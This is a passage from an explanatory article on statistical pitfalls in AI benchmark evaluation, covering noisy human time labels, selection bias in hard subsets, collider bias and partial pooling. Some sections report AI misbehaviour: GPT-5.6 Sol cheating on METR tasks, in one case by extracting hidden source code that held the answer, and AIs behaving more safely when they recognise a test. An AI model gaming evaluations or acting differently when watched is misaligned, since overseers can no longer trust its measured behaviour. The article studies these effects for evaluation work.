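Rein agrees that a failure by someone with suitable expertise is evidence that a task is harder. He suggests using survival analysis, a set of methods from medicine for cases where researchers know only that an event had not happened by a certain time. METR left failures out because it would need more attempts per task to use them well. Some failures are also hard to interpret, because a person who quickly submits a wrong answer may not have been close to running out of time.

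*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, LessWrong, 29 November 2026) reanalysed METR's data. Counting failed human attempts raised the AIs' time horizons by 28–47%. Including the uncertainty in human times widened the intervals around the horizons by 14%, a small change given how wide they already were.

Correcting for the failed attempts moves the estimates in the opposite direction to METR's noise correction. Simply applying both corrections to Claude Opus 4.6 would give a horizon of about 10 to 11 hours, not far below the original 12. The actual combined effect may differ, since more realistic times for the failed attempts would also change the amount of noise. Even so, it would be a mistake to treat the 36% reduction as the net effect of errors in human time.

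Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis, presumably because the errors change all the horizons by a similar factor. If the correction had raised the earliest AI's horizon by 28% and the latest one's by 47%, their ratio would have changed by a fifth of a doubling. Horizons grew by about six and a half doublings from the early version of GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, so the doubling time would have changed by around 3%.

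The lengths of the horizons themselves are much less certain. Witkin objects that METR's human times come from a very small and biased sample of its peers. ErnestScribbler's results suggest that if METR's participants were systematically faster or slower than typical professionals, by as much as individual participants differ from one another, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3. An AI with a measured horizon of four hours could then have one of less than two hours or more than nine by the standards of typical professionals.

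A bias that grows with task length could also change the trend. More skilled people may have taken on the harder tasks, which would make the long tasks' labels too short relative to the others. Horizons would then have grown faster than METR estimated. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this with the public data and has asked METR for more data.

### Tasks that are unusually hard for AIs

Difficulty labels might be better if they combined the time a task takes humans with other features of the task. AI agents seem much stronger at some kinds of work than at others, and a popular explanation is that they do best where they can easily check their progress and don't need new ideas. One researcher with access to METR's task data investigated whether features like these predict which tasks are unusually hard for AIs, given how long they take humans.

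The researcher had GPT-5.4 explore each of the longer software and research tasks and rate it on about 25 features, most of them yes-or-no questions. These included whether an AI can check its exact score as often as it likes, whether the task resembles common training material, and whether known approaches are enough to solve it. The researcher measured unusual difficulty as the gap between an AI's observed success rate and the rate its fitted time horizon curve predicts, averaged over four AIs from OpenAI and Anthropic.

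Almost none of the features had a clear effect. The three the researcher had named in advance as most promising had small effects with wide intervals, and one of them pointed in the wrong direction. Among the others, only the sufficiency of known approaches had a statistically significant effect in the expected direction, and it was barely significant, on one of three metrics.

The researcher found the approach unpromising but mostly attributed this to the method and the data. METR's suite covers a narrow range of work that a program can score, and GPT-5.4's ratings received only limited checks. Any error in the human times also directly affects the measure of unusual difficulty. A three-hour task labelled twelve hours will look surprisingly easy for AIs even if nothing about it suits them. About a fifth of expert estimates are wrong by more than a factor of four, so such errors could easily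 hide a real effect.

The null result is therefore weak evidence that the kind of task doesn't matter, and the researcher still believes it does. The large differences in success between kinds of research work at OpenAI support this belief, although the jobs may also differ in length.

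## Groups defined by the results themselves

Before any AI attempts a set of tasks, evaluators can group them by subject, number of steps or how long they take a human. Other groups depend on the results, such as the tasks an AI failed, the answers it got right, or the runs in which it didn't cheat. Chance affects which tasks or runs end up in these groups, so a success rate calculated within one can be wrong in a predictable direction, and a larger benchmark won't correct the error.

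### Regression to the mean

If an AI has exactly a 50% chance of success on each of 200 tasks and attempts each task four times, its chance of failing all four runs at a given task is 0.5⁴ = 1/16, so about 12 tasks will look impossible. If the evaluator calls these 12 the hard set, the AI's score on it is 0%, because a single success would have kept a task out. If the AI attempts the same tasks again, it will succeed about half the time, although neither the tasks nor the AI has changed. This effect is called regression to the mean. Cases picked for an extreme result tend to have a less extreme one next time, because luck contributed to the first.

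The size of the effect depends on how much the tasks really differ. A task with success probability p fails K runs out of K with probability (1 − p)ᴷ, so the average success probability in the hard set is

E[p | K failures] = E[p(1 − p)ᴷ] / E[(1 − p)ᴷ]

The table applies this to four sets of 200 tasks, each with an average success probability of 50%. In each set, the evaluator picks the tasks that fail all four runs.

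| Success probabilities | Tasks in the hard set | Score in the original runs | Expected score in new runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50% | 12 or 13 | 0% | 50% |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 40 | 0% | 17% |
| U-shaped, Beta(½, ½) | 55 | 0% | 10% |
| Half 0%, half 100% | 100 | 0% | 0% |

Real benchmarks are probably closer to the bottom of the table, since most sets of runs in METR's data either all succeeded or all failed. But evaluators often select tasks based on a single run, which makes the problem worse. If success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the AI fails half the tasks in a single run, and its true success rate on those tasks averages 33%.

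*MedPRMBench* (2026), a benchmark for finding errors in medical reasoning, has a hard subset defined partly by one model's results. A case qualifies only if GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered the underlying question wrongly in all eight runs, and if the kind of error planted in the reasoning meets three conditions. Nine leading AIs scored on average only 1.5 points lower on these 700 cases than on the full set of 6,500. Luck in GPT-4o-mini's runs is unlikely to be the main reason for the small gap, because even a model with a 25% chance of answering a question correctly would fail all eight runs only one time in ten. More likely, GPT-4o-mini's failure to answer a question is a poor predictor of how hard stronger AIs find it to spot an error in someone else's answer.

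### Difficulty levels based on AI results

Some benchmarks sort every item by how many AIs solved it. *Diversity in Unity, Theory in Practice* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents CMiLBench, a benchmark of 24,663 items in Tibetan, Mongolian and Uyghur. The researchers gave the items to 14 AIs. An item with one correct answer counts as "Very Hard" if at most two AIs got it right, "Hard" if three to five did, and so on up to "Very Easy" for 12 or more. The paper then evaluates the same 14 AIs on the benchmark.

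The average score of the 14 AIs on the "Very Hard" questions of this type therefore can't exceed 2/14, or 14%, and on the "Very Easy" ones it can't be below 86%. These limits would hold even if all the questions were equally difficult. If all 14 AIs guessed independently on four-option questions, 28% of the questions would be classed as "Very Hard", 61% as "Hard" and the rest as easier. The AIs would score about 11% on the "Very Hard" questions, well below the 25% expected from guessing. A fifteenth AI that also guessed would average 25% at every level.

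CMiLBench ran its AIs at temperature zero, so a second run would mostly repeat the same guesses and the difficulty levels would look reliable. An evaluator would have to rephrase the questions or test other AIs to show the effect of luck.

*LingLanMedBench* (2026), a benchmark on traditional Chinese medicine, also uses the scores of 14 AIs, but it ranks items by

D = (1 − average score) + 0.5 × spread of the scores

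and puts the top 400 items from each of 13 tasks in its hard subset. The second term means that an item on which the AIs disagree can rank above one on which they all do slightly worse. "Hard" here partly means "divisive", so a low score on this subset needs a different reading from a low score on long tasks.

### Test sets that keep what earlier AIs failed

A stricter approach is to drop the items that AIs get right. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) uses sentences that linguists wrote in 30 languages to test points of grammar absent from English, and keeps only those that misled at least two of five AIs. On this test, most AIs are close to chance at telling correct sentences from incorrect ones, and the best scores 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. AIs that were near chance on these sentences did clearly better on unfiltered errors, with scores of 0.68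 to 0.94.

A filter like this can produce results near chance by itself. If five AIs each judged every sentence correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, two or more of them would be wrong on about 8% of sentences. Their original answers on those sentences would be right only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If they judged those sentences again, they would be right 90% of the time.

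However, luck can't explain most of M-GATE's result. The benchmark covers 53 AIs, and most of those outside the panel of five also do badly, even though they had no influence on the selection. The selected sentences must therefore be hard for AIs in general. But they aren't a fair sample of the sentences a writer would want checked, so "near chance" describes performance on a deliberately difficult set, not a typical rate of grammatical mistakes.

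The AIs used for filtering are at a disadvantage even in new runs. Take two equally good AIs, A and B, that each have a 90% chance of success on half of the tasks and a 10% chance on the other half. Which half a task falls in for A is unrelated to which half it falls in for B. If an evaluator keeps the tasks that A fails in one run, nine out of ten of them will come from A's weak half. In new runs, A's expected score on the filtered set is

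0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 90% = 18%

while B's is 50%. The filter has selected for A's particular weaknesses, and those persist.

AIs that share a training history with A are likely to share some of these weaknesses. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) tested this by filtering evaluation sets with one language model and comparing how several others ranked before and after. Models derived from the same pretrained model as the filter never rose in rank. Progress on such a set is also hard to interpret, because a new AI can outscore the one used for filtering just by having different weaknesses.

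Selection can favour an AI too. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) studied how well AIs adapt when something in their software environment changes, such as a folder becoming read-only. To make sure every task was solvable, they kept only those that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had solved at least once both before and after the change. GPT-5.5 was also one of the seven AIs they evaluated, and had the highest score on the unchanged tasks in all three test sets. Its lead is probably too large because the test sets exclude tasks that only another AI could solve, though it may well be the best of the seven. Singh and colleagues used a different, weaker AI to balance the sets by difficulty, which avoids a second bias of the same kind.

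### Separate runs and separate AIs

An evaluator can correct for luck by defining the groups with one set of runs and measuring success with another. In the evenly spread case from the table, 40 of the 200 tasks fail all four runs. Running each of these tasks four more times would add 160 runs to the original 800, and would estimate the true rate of 17% with a standard error of about 3.5 points. If more runs aren't possible, the evaluator can use two of the original four for selection and two for measurement. About 67 tasks then fail both selection runs, with a true rate of 25% and a standard error of about 4 points. This hard set is less hard than the first, because two failures identify difficult tasks less reliably than four.

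New runs give an unbiased estimate of how one AI does on the selected tasks, but as A's 18% shows, they don't make a comparison with other AIs fair. For that, the evaluator needs to define the groups using AIs outside the comparison, preferably from other developers. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (Truong, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) studied how AIs respond to different writing styles. It sorted questions into ten difficulty groups by the average performance of all the AIs under evaluation on the original wording, then reweighted the results on the reworded versions by group. The luck in the original runs didn't carry over directly to the reworded results, but the groups still reflect the strengths and weaknesses of the AIs being compared.

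Another option is to make hard tasks without using anyone's results. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested seven AIs as judges that pick the better of two answers. Most judges scored above 90% on most parts of the test, so the researchers made two hard subsets. One contains 245 items that at least one of the seven judged wrongly. For the other, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote both answers in 139 pairs to make them harder to tell apart, without using the judges' errors.

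The first subset adds less information than it seems to. If the same verdicts both select the items and score the judges, the subset contains every error by any judge. A judge with e errors then scores 1 − e/245 on the subset and 1 − e/N on the full set of N items, so the gaps between judges look larger but their order stays the same. The constructed subset can provide new evidence. On that subset, the two judges that were best at noticing omitted qualifications were among the three worst overall, so selection probably doesn't fully explain a similar pattern in the first subset.

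With 139 items instead of 245, standard errors are about a third larger at the same success rate. The constructed subset isn't fully independent of the judges either, because Gemini 2.5 Pro is one of the seven judges.

### Keeping only the correct answers

Evaluators sometimes analyse only the runs that succeeded. This can distort the results even if luck plays no part, because success may have several causes.

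Many AIs write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer. The reasoning is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. Suppose an AI relies on its written reasoning in half of all cases and, independently, knows a shortcut to the answer in half. It answers correctly if at least one of these is true, and incorrectly otherwise. It then answers 75% of questions correctly, and relies on its reasoning in 50/75 = 67% of the correct cases, compared with 50% of all cases. The two causes are also no longer independent among correct answers, because an AI that answered correctly without a shortcut must have relied on its reasoning. Statisticians call this selection on a common effect, or collider bias.

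*Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (Pan and Pan, 2026) measured how much keeping only correct answers changes the results. The problems were chains and networks of arithmetic operations. Each AI received the original problem and, separately, a version with one intermediate value changed. A program calculated the new correct answer, and the AI "complied" if it gave that answer. Pan and Pan could therefore measure compliance on every problem, including those the AI had originally got wrong.

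Let C = 1 if the original answer is correct and A = 1 if the AI complies with the change. The compliance rate among correct answers is E[AC]/E[C], so the gap between that rate and the overall one is

E[AC]/E[C] − E[A] = Cov(A, C) / Pr(C = 1)

The compliance rate among correct answers equals the overall rate only if compliance and correctness are uncorrelated. GLM-5.3, an AI model from Zhipu, both answered correctly and complied on 299 of 1,000 problems, only answered correctly on 216, only complied on 208, and did neither on 277. It therefore complied on 50.7% of all problems (507/1,000) and 58.1% of those it answered correctly (299/515), a gap of 7.4 percentage points (95% interval 4.3 to 10.4).

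Three other AIs had gaps of 1.6, 2.4 and 6.0 points. All are positive, but only the largest is statistically significant on its own.

Pan and Pan also split GLM-5.3's results by the number of operations that they could edit in each problem.

| Operations | Problems | Correct originally | Compliance, all | Compliance, correct only | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 115 | 75% | 92.2% | 94.2% | +2.0 |
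| 2 | 104 | 66% | 75.0% | 73.9% | −1.1 |
| 3 | 232 | 56% | 37.9% | 40.8% | +2.8 |
| 5 | 223 | 51% | 42.6% | 49.6% | +7.0 |
| 7 | 100 | 42% | 32.0% | 40.5% | +8.5 |
| 8 | 123 | 36% | 41.5% | 50.0% | +8.5 |
| 11 | 103 | 30% | 55.3% | 61.3% | +6.0 |

Accuracy on the original problems falls with every increase in the number of operations, but compliance is higher at 11 operations than at any number from three to eight. Pan and Pan conclude that the count does not consistently order the groups by difficulty, and suggest chance or the structure of the largest problems as possible reasons. Chance alone seems unlikely, since compliance at 11 operations is about three standard errors above the average for three to eight. Another possibility is that the edit gives the AI an intermediate value, which shortens some problems. That would also explain why GLM-5.3 did better on the edited one-step problems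 than on the original ones. Whatever the reason, a measure that orders tasks well for one outcome can fail for another.

Differences between these groups account for 43% of the overall gap, with an interval from 27% to 69%. Keeping only correct answers raises the share of problems with few operations, on which compliance is higher. The remaining 57% arises within the groups, so splitting by number of operations would not remove it. Pan and Pan found no sign of shortcuts in these runs and can't say what causes the within-group part.

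The study is stronger evidence about selection than about faithfulness. To comply, the AI has to solve a second arithmetic problem that closely resembles the first, so an AI that solves one is, unsurprisingly, more likely to solve the other. Pan and Pan tested only arithmetic at accuracies below 100%, and it is unknown whether gaps of this size occur with reasoning in ordinary language. Their advice still follows from the formula. They recommend using all the answers whenever the outcome of interest can be observed for all of them, and otherwise stating that the rate applies only to correct answers.

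### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

Failures are a natural place to look for faulty tasks, but the fault rate among them overstates the rate in the benchmark as a whole. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers reviewed 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems. These were the problems that o3, an earlier OpenAI model, had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least 59.4% of them, or 82 problems, had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions:

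- in 49, the tests demanded details of the solution that the description didn't mention, such as a particular function name;
- in 26, the tests checked for additional features that the description didn't ask for;
- seven had other flaws.

Tests that reject correct solutions cause failures, so problems with such tests are concentrated among those o3 failed. If none of the other 362 problems had flaws, the rate for the whole benchmark would be 82/500 = 16%. The true rate is at least that high, but OpenAI's audit doesn't show how much higher. Few of the other 362 are likely to have tests that reject correct work, since o3 passed them regularly. Some could have tests that are too lenient, which an audit of failures would miss.

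OpenAI's later audit of another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, began with an automated screening of all 731 public tasks. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of them are broken. The 59.4% for SWE-bench Verified is not comparable, because it refers only to a subset chosen for its failures. The comparable figure for the whole of SWE-bench Verified is somewhere above 16%, though the audits still differ in scope because the later one also looked for tests that let incomplete solutions pass.

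The audit also shows that a "hard" group based on failures can consist mostly of flawed problems, as the 138 problems do, and success on such a group might not indicate skill. The best AIs score around 97%, so they fail only about 15 problems and must solve at least 67 of the 82 flawed ones. Some may guess correctly what the tests require. But OpenAI also found that leading AIs could recall details of some problems or their solutions from training, and AIs that can do this have an advantage on the flawed problems.

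### GPT-5.6 Sol and the runs with cheating

When an AI cheats, the evaluator has to decide what to do with a run that has no valid result. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the Time Horizon 1.1 suite and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public AI tested with the same software. METR counts it as cheating when an AI exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

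The estimated 50% time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR treats these runs.

| Cheating runs count as | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | How long are the tasks that the AI completes honestly half the time? |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | How long are they if we look only at runs without cheating? |
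| Successes | Over 270 hours | Not given | How long are the tasks that the AI passes by any means half the time? |

None of the three rules directly shows how well GPT-5.6 Sol would do if it could not cheat, which is the question of most interest. If an AI solves a task honestly in four of ten runs, fails honestly in two and cheats in four, the rules give success rates of 40%, 67% and 80%. Had it been unable to cheat, it might have solved none, some or all of the four runs in which it cheated, so its success rate could be anywhere from 40% to 80%. The 67% figure is correct only if it would have solved those four runs at the same rate as the other six. But an AI may well cheat mainly when it is stuck, in which case the runs without cheating are the ones that were going well.

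Dropping runs also changes the mix of tasks. It left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong AI, which helps explain why the upper end of its interval is more than five years of full-time work.

METR normally counts cheating as failure, and the resulting 11.3 hours is the most useful of the three figures for someone who needs honest work. It probably understates capability somewhat, since GPT-5.6 Sol may have cheated on some tasks that it could have solved. METR doesn't consider any of the figures robust. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the AI was not far ahead of its competitors, which makes 270 hours implausible. A better estimate would require closing the loopholes and running the tasks again, ideally all the affected tasks, not just those where METR caught this AI cheating.

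### Runs in which the AI says it is being tested

AIs sometimes write in their reasoning that they are probably in a test. Evaluators of misbehaviour may compare runs with and without such a remark. A lower rate of misbehaviour in runs with the remark does not by itself show that the AI behaves well because it knows it is being watched.

The split alone can't show this, because the remark happens during the run. In the next example, the remark has no effect.

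| Scenario | Runs | Runs with the remark | Misbehaviour, with or without the remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obviously artificial | 100 | 60 | 5% |
| Realistic | 100 | 10 | 20% |

The 70 runs with the remark include 60 × 5% + 10 × 20% = 5 cases of misbehaviour, or 7%. The other 130 include 40 × 5% + 90 × 20% = 20 cases, or 15%. Misbehaviour looks about twice as common without the remark, purely because the artificial scenario prompts more remarks and less misbehaviour. The 15% is also a poor estimate of how often the AI misbehaves outside tests, where the rate would be 20% if real use resembles the realistic scenario.

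According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), work by Aranguri implies that the prompt largely determines how likely an AI is to mention a test, before the AI has written any reasoning. Comparing runs of the same prompt removes differences between prompts, but not differences that arise within a run. For example, longer reasoning gives the AI more opportunities both to mention a test and to reconsider a bad plan.

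To measure an effect, the evaluator has to change something and leave the rest alone. In a task about bets and donations in *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how AIs' own values bias their answers, runs in which the AI remarked on being tested had less bias. This comparison only splits the results. The researchers then repeated the experiment with a sentence at the start of each prompt saying that it was part of an evaluation. For almost all the AIs they tested, this increased the number of such remarks and reduced the bias, in most cases by a lot. This is good evidence that the added sentence has an effect, but it doesn't show that the remarks do, since an AI could also take the sentence as a hint to be careful.

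Other experiments change the remarks themselves, and *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes their results as mixed. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff inserted text into the reasoning of several open-weight AIs and found that stated awareness had little effect on benchmark behaviour. In counterfactual tests from 2025, by contrast, reasoning about being tested reduced covert actions. Both results may be right, since the experiments tested different AIs and different kinds of behaviour.

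An AI can also respond to being tested without mentioning it. In another experiment in the same paper, AIs trained on documents about how evaluations work scored as safer on safety benchmarks without remarking that they were being tested. The group without remarks can therefore include runs in which the AI recognised the test. The split also depends on which text the evaluator reads. For Claude Opus 4.8, *Value Leakage* reports more signs of awareness in the full reasoning than in the summaries. As with mislabelled tasks, such errors tend to make the two groups look more alike, so finding no difference between them doesn't establish that recognising a test has no effect.

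## Partial pooling across groups

An evaluator with a small group of tasks can use the group's own success rate, which is noisy, or a rate from a larger set of tasks, which is biased. Partial pooling estimates each group's rate as a weighted average of the group's own result and a prediction based on the other groups. The group's own result gets more weight when the group has more tasks. Statisticians also call this shrinkage, because it pulls unusual results towards the prediction.

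### The weight on a group's own result

Let Sₖ be the observed success rate in group k and fₖ the prediction for that group. The combined estimate is

w × Sₖ + (1 − w) × fₖ

The observed rate has a sampling variance of σ², which is the square of its standard error. The prediction also misses the true rate by some amount, and A is the average square of that miss over all groups. If the predictions are typically off by 10 percentage points, A = 0.10² = 0.01. As long as the two errors are unrelated, the mean squared error of the combination is

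w²σ² + (1 − w)²A

which is smallest when

w = A / (A + σ²)

If an AI solves 2 of 10 tasks in a group, σ² = 0.2 × 0.8 / 10 = 0.016. With a prediction of 40% and A = 0.01, the weight on the observed rate is 0.01/0.026 = 0.38, and the estimate is 0.38 × 20% + 0.62 × 40% = 32%. The table shows how this changes with group size, with errors in percentage points.

| Result | Standard error of own rate | Weight on own rate | Combined estimate | Typical error of combined estimate |
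|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 17.9 | 24% | 35% | 8.7 |
| 2 of 10 | 12.6 | 38% | 32% | 7.8 |
| 20 of 100 | 4.0 | 86% | 23% | 3.7 |

The prediction has the same effect here as 16 extra tasks with a success rate of 40%. Adding 6.4 successes and 9.6 failures to the AI's 2 successes and 8 failures raises the estimate from 20% to 32% (8.4 out of 26). The same 16 tasks would have little effect on the estimate for a group of a hundred.

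Merging and splitting are the two extremes of this formula. If all groups match their predictions exactly, A is zero and each group's own result gets no weight. If the predictions are useless, A is large and the estimate is nearly the group's own rate. When A and σ² are equal, the combination has half the mean squared error of either source alone.

### Estimating A and σ²

Nobody knows A in advance, but an evaluator with many groups can estimate it. The squared gap between a group's observed rate and its prediction averages A + σ², because it includes both the prediction's miss and the noise in the observed rate. Subtracting the noise gives

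A ≈ average of [(Sₖ − fₖ)² − σₖ²] over all groups

with any negative result set to zero. If 40 groups of ten tasks differ from their predictions by a typical 16 points, for example, then A ≈ 0.026 − 0.016 = 0.01. Taking A from the same data in this way makes the method "empirical Bayes". A fully Bayesian analysis would instead start from a probability distribution for A.

If an AI fails all ten tasks in a group, the usual formula for the sampling variance, Sₖ(1 − Sₖ)/n, gives σ² = 0. The group's own result then gets a weight of 100%, and the estimate stays at 0%, even though an AI with a true success rate of 20% could also fail all ten. A better estimate of σ² uses the same per-task variance for every group and divides it by the number of tasks in the group. With a per-task variance of 0.16, the estimate for this group would be 25%.

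Repeated runs can also make σ² too small. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) shows that if an evaluator treats every run as a separate task, the standard error keeps shrinking as runs are added, even with only 20 tasks. In the group of ten, suppose the AI attempts each task four times and gets the same result on all four attempts. Counting this as 8 successes in 40 would raise the weight from 38% to 71% and move the estimate from 32% to 26%, even though the extra runs add no information about other tasks of this kind.

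The idea is much older than AI evaluation. Charles Stein and Willard James showed in 1961 that shrinking separate estimates of three or more averages towards a common value can always reduce their total squared error, assuming the errors are normally distributed with a known variance. In 1979, Robert Fay and Roger Herriot applied the idea to census data to estimate incomes in small places, a field now called small-area estimation. They shrank each place's figure towards a prediction from a linear regression instead of one overall average. The same weights appear elsewhere in AI research. *PEBS* (2026), for instance, uses them to adjust for differences between the human raters whose judgements help train AIs.

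### A test on language models

Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, tested empirical Bayes on four small language models. They used many question sets, each with between 40 and more than 200 groups, mostly defined by topic. They treated an AI's success rate on all the questions in a group as the truth, then drew a small sample in which the smaller groups had around ten questions. From this sample they calculated three estimates for each group:

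- the separate estimate, which is the group's own success rate;
- a regression estimate, which predicts the rate from the text of the questions, the AI's confidence in its answers and which AI it is;
- the empirical Bayes combination of the two.

They repeated this 1,000 times. On multiple-choice questions, the mean squared error of the combination was on average 30% lower than that of the separate estimates and 20% lower than that of the regression. To get the same 30% reduction from separate estimates, an evaluator would need about 43% more questions in every group.

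In another test, all groups had the same number of questions. The next table shows the mean squared error relative to that of separate estimates, for the median question set.

| Questions per group | Regression alone | Empirical Bayes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 1.03 | 0.84 |
| 50 | 1.52 | 0.86 |

Regression alone is slightly better than separate estimates for groups of 10 but much worse for groups of 50, because larger groups reduce the noise in the separate estimates but not the bias in the regression. Empirical Bayes keeps most of its advantage.

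Empirical Bayes isn't always the most accurate method, though. On the text-generation tasks of BIG-bench, a large collection of varied tests, the typical error was about 3 points for separate estimates, 4 for empirical Bayes and 14 for the regression. Most BIG-bench groups are large, so there was little noise to remove. With the best possible weights, the combination can't do worse on average than separate estimates, so some of the estimated weights must have been wrong.

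The 30% gain is also unlikely to carry over to groups based on difficulty. Fogliato and colleagues found that the text of the questions contributed little to the regression, which mostly predicted similar scores for all of one AI's groups. The method therefore shrank each group's estimate roughly towards the AI's overall score. That is reasonable for topics on which an AI does about equally well, but an AI's success rates on easy and hard tasks can differ greatly.

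In the earlier benchmark with true rates of 90%, 60% and 20%, the groups differ so much from the pooled score of 74% that A is about 0.11, and the hard group's own result gets a weight of 88%. The remaining 12% goes to the pooled score and raises the estimate by 7 points on average. Shrinking towards the pooled score therefore makes the hard group's estimate slightly worse, with a typical error of 13.0 points compared with 12.6 for its own rate alone, even when the evaluator knows A exactly.

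### Predicting from features of the group

A better prediction for a hard group would take its difficulty into account. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for doing this with several features at once. Its groups are made up of people, not tasks. In the main example, a statistical model predicts which diabetes patients will soon return to hospital, and the evaluator wants to know how well it works for each combination of race, age and gender. A sample of 5,000 patients contained only six Hispanic women over 80. Of the 32 groups, eight had fewer than ten patients and nearly half had fewer than 25.

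The method fits a linear regression to the group results. Some of its features apply to many groups, such as an indicator for each age band. Others apply to just one, such as an indicator for Hispanic women over 80. The fit minimises

sum over groups of (fitted rate − observed rate)² / σₖ² + λ × (sum of the absolute values of the coefficients)

With λ = 0, the indicators for single groups allow the regression to reproduce every observed rate exactly, which gives the separate estimates. A very large λ forces all the coefficients to zero, so every group gets the same estimate. For values in between, broad features explain as much as they can, and a single group's estimate deviates from what they predict only if its data clearly support this. Herlihy and colleagues choose λ by cross-validation, fitting the regression to part of the data and testing it on the rest.

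The structured regression estimates were much more accurate than separate estimates for each group, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. Their 95% intervals were up to 20% narrower and still contained the true values about as often as they should. James–Stein and empirical Bayes estimates, which shrank towards a single average without using the extra features, were about as accurate overall, although structured regression tended to be best for the small groups.

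For AI tasks, length and subject could serve as the broad features. In the earlier example of three-hour cybersecurity tasks, the AI's true success rate is 70% on all tasks, 65% on cybersecurity tasks of any length and 40% on two-to-four-hour tasks in any subject. If cybersecurity tasks have the same mix of lengths as the rest, their lower rate reflects the subject. Suppose that length and subject have separate effects that add up on the log-odds scale, log(p/(1 − p)). The prediction for two-to-four-hour cybersecurity tasks is then

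log-odds = −0.41 + (0.62 − 0.85) = −0.64

which corresponds to 35%. The true rate is 30%, so this is closer than the 40% for all tasks of that length. If the AI solves one of the four cybersecurity tasks and such predictions are typically off by 10 points, the four tasks get a weight of 16% and the final estimate is 33%. The method no longer forces the evaluator to choose a single reference class. But it does assume that length and subject have separate effects, and four tasks are far too few to test that assumption.

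### Hierarchical models

A hierarchical model estimates the group rates, their average and their spread all at once. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, present a framework and software for such models from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AIs. For one AI and several groups, a simple version is

successes in group k ~ Binomial(nₖ, pₖ)

log(pₖ / (1 − pₖ)) = μ + uₖ

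uₖ ~ Normal(0, τ²)

The first line describes the noise from having nₖ tasks. On the log-odds scale, μ is the average of the groups, uₖ is group k's deviation from that average, and τ² has the same role as A. Working with log-odds keeps every estimated rate between 0% and 100%. An evaluator can replace μ with a prediction based on difficulty, or add levels, such as subdomains within domains.

The workflow is as follows.

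1. Choose a distribution for the results, such as the binomial for successes and failures.
2. Choose the levels, and give μ and τ prior distributions that express which values are plausible before seeing the data.
3. Simulate results from the priors alone. If they regularly produce absurd results, such as higher success on hard tasks than on easy ones, change the priors.
4. Fit the statistical model with Markov chain Monte Carlo. This method takes a long random walk through the possible values of all the unknowns and spends more time at values that fit the data and priors well.
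5. Check that several separate walks agree, and that data simulated from the fitted model look like the real data.
6. Fit alternatives with different assumptions and compare how well each should predict new data. HiBayES uses the widely applicable information criterion (WAIC) for this, which resembles AIC.
7. Read off an estimate and an interval for each group.

The second and third lines of the formula and the priors add assumptions that separate estimates don't need. In particular, the normal distribution implies that groups very far from the average are rare.

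Luettgau and colleagues first apply the framework to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic AI, with 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The estimated success rates are 47% for coding (interval 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (83% to 85%). The ordinary 95% intervals are almost the same, 44% to 50% and 83% to 85%, as one would expect with this much data. Luettgau and colleagues argue that the usual standard errors are much narrower and would make an evaluator overconfident, but they compare one standard error with a 95% interval.

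They also call the simple average over all the questions, about 78%, an overestimate because most of the questions test reasoning. Their own overall estimate is about two thirds, midway between the estimates for the two domains. But the two figures differ only in how they weight the domains, and neither is wrong in itself.

The framework is more useful for their data on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI assistants at three levels of difficulty. Four AIs attempted each task about ten times per setting, and some of them did so with several levels of reasoning effort. On most tasks the runs either all succeeded or all failed. A binomial model doesn't expect so many extreme results if the tasks in a group have similar success probabilities. Luettgau and colleagues therefore also fitted a beta-binomial model, in which each task has its own success probability θ:

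θ ~ Beta(pφ, (1 − p)φ)

Here p is the expected success rate given the AI, the difficulty level, the reasoning effort and the task, and φ determines how much θ varies around p. A small φ puts most tasks near 0% or 100%. This version had a clearly better WAIC, so comparing the versions revealed a wrong assumption that a table of group rates would not have shown.

*Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) extends the approach with a mixture of beta distributions, which can fit more varied patterns. With pooling across tasks, its estimates from 5 runs per task closely follow reference values from 80 runs.

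In the GAIA results, more reasoning effort helped OpenAI's o3-mini at every level of difficulty. It also helped OpenAI's o1 on easy and medium tasks, but the interval for hard tasks included zero, so the effect there is uncertain. Luettgau and colleagues conclude that reasoning effort was not effective for o1 on hard tasks, which is a stronger claim than the interval supports.

They also propose treating two AIs as equivalent if one's interval lies entirely inside the other's. This rule is unreliable for small groups. If one AI solves 5 of 10 hard tasks and another solves 60 of 100, the Bayesian intervals are 23% to 77% and 50% to 69%. The second lies inside the first, but the true rates could easily be 30% and 60%. To show that two AIs are equivalent, the evaluator would need a narrow interval around the difference between their success rates.

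### NIST's mixed models

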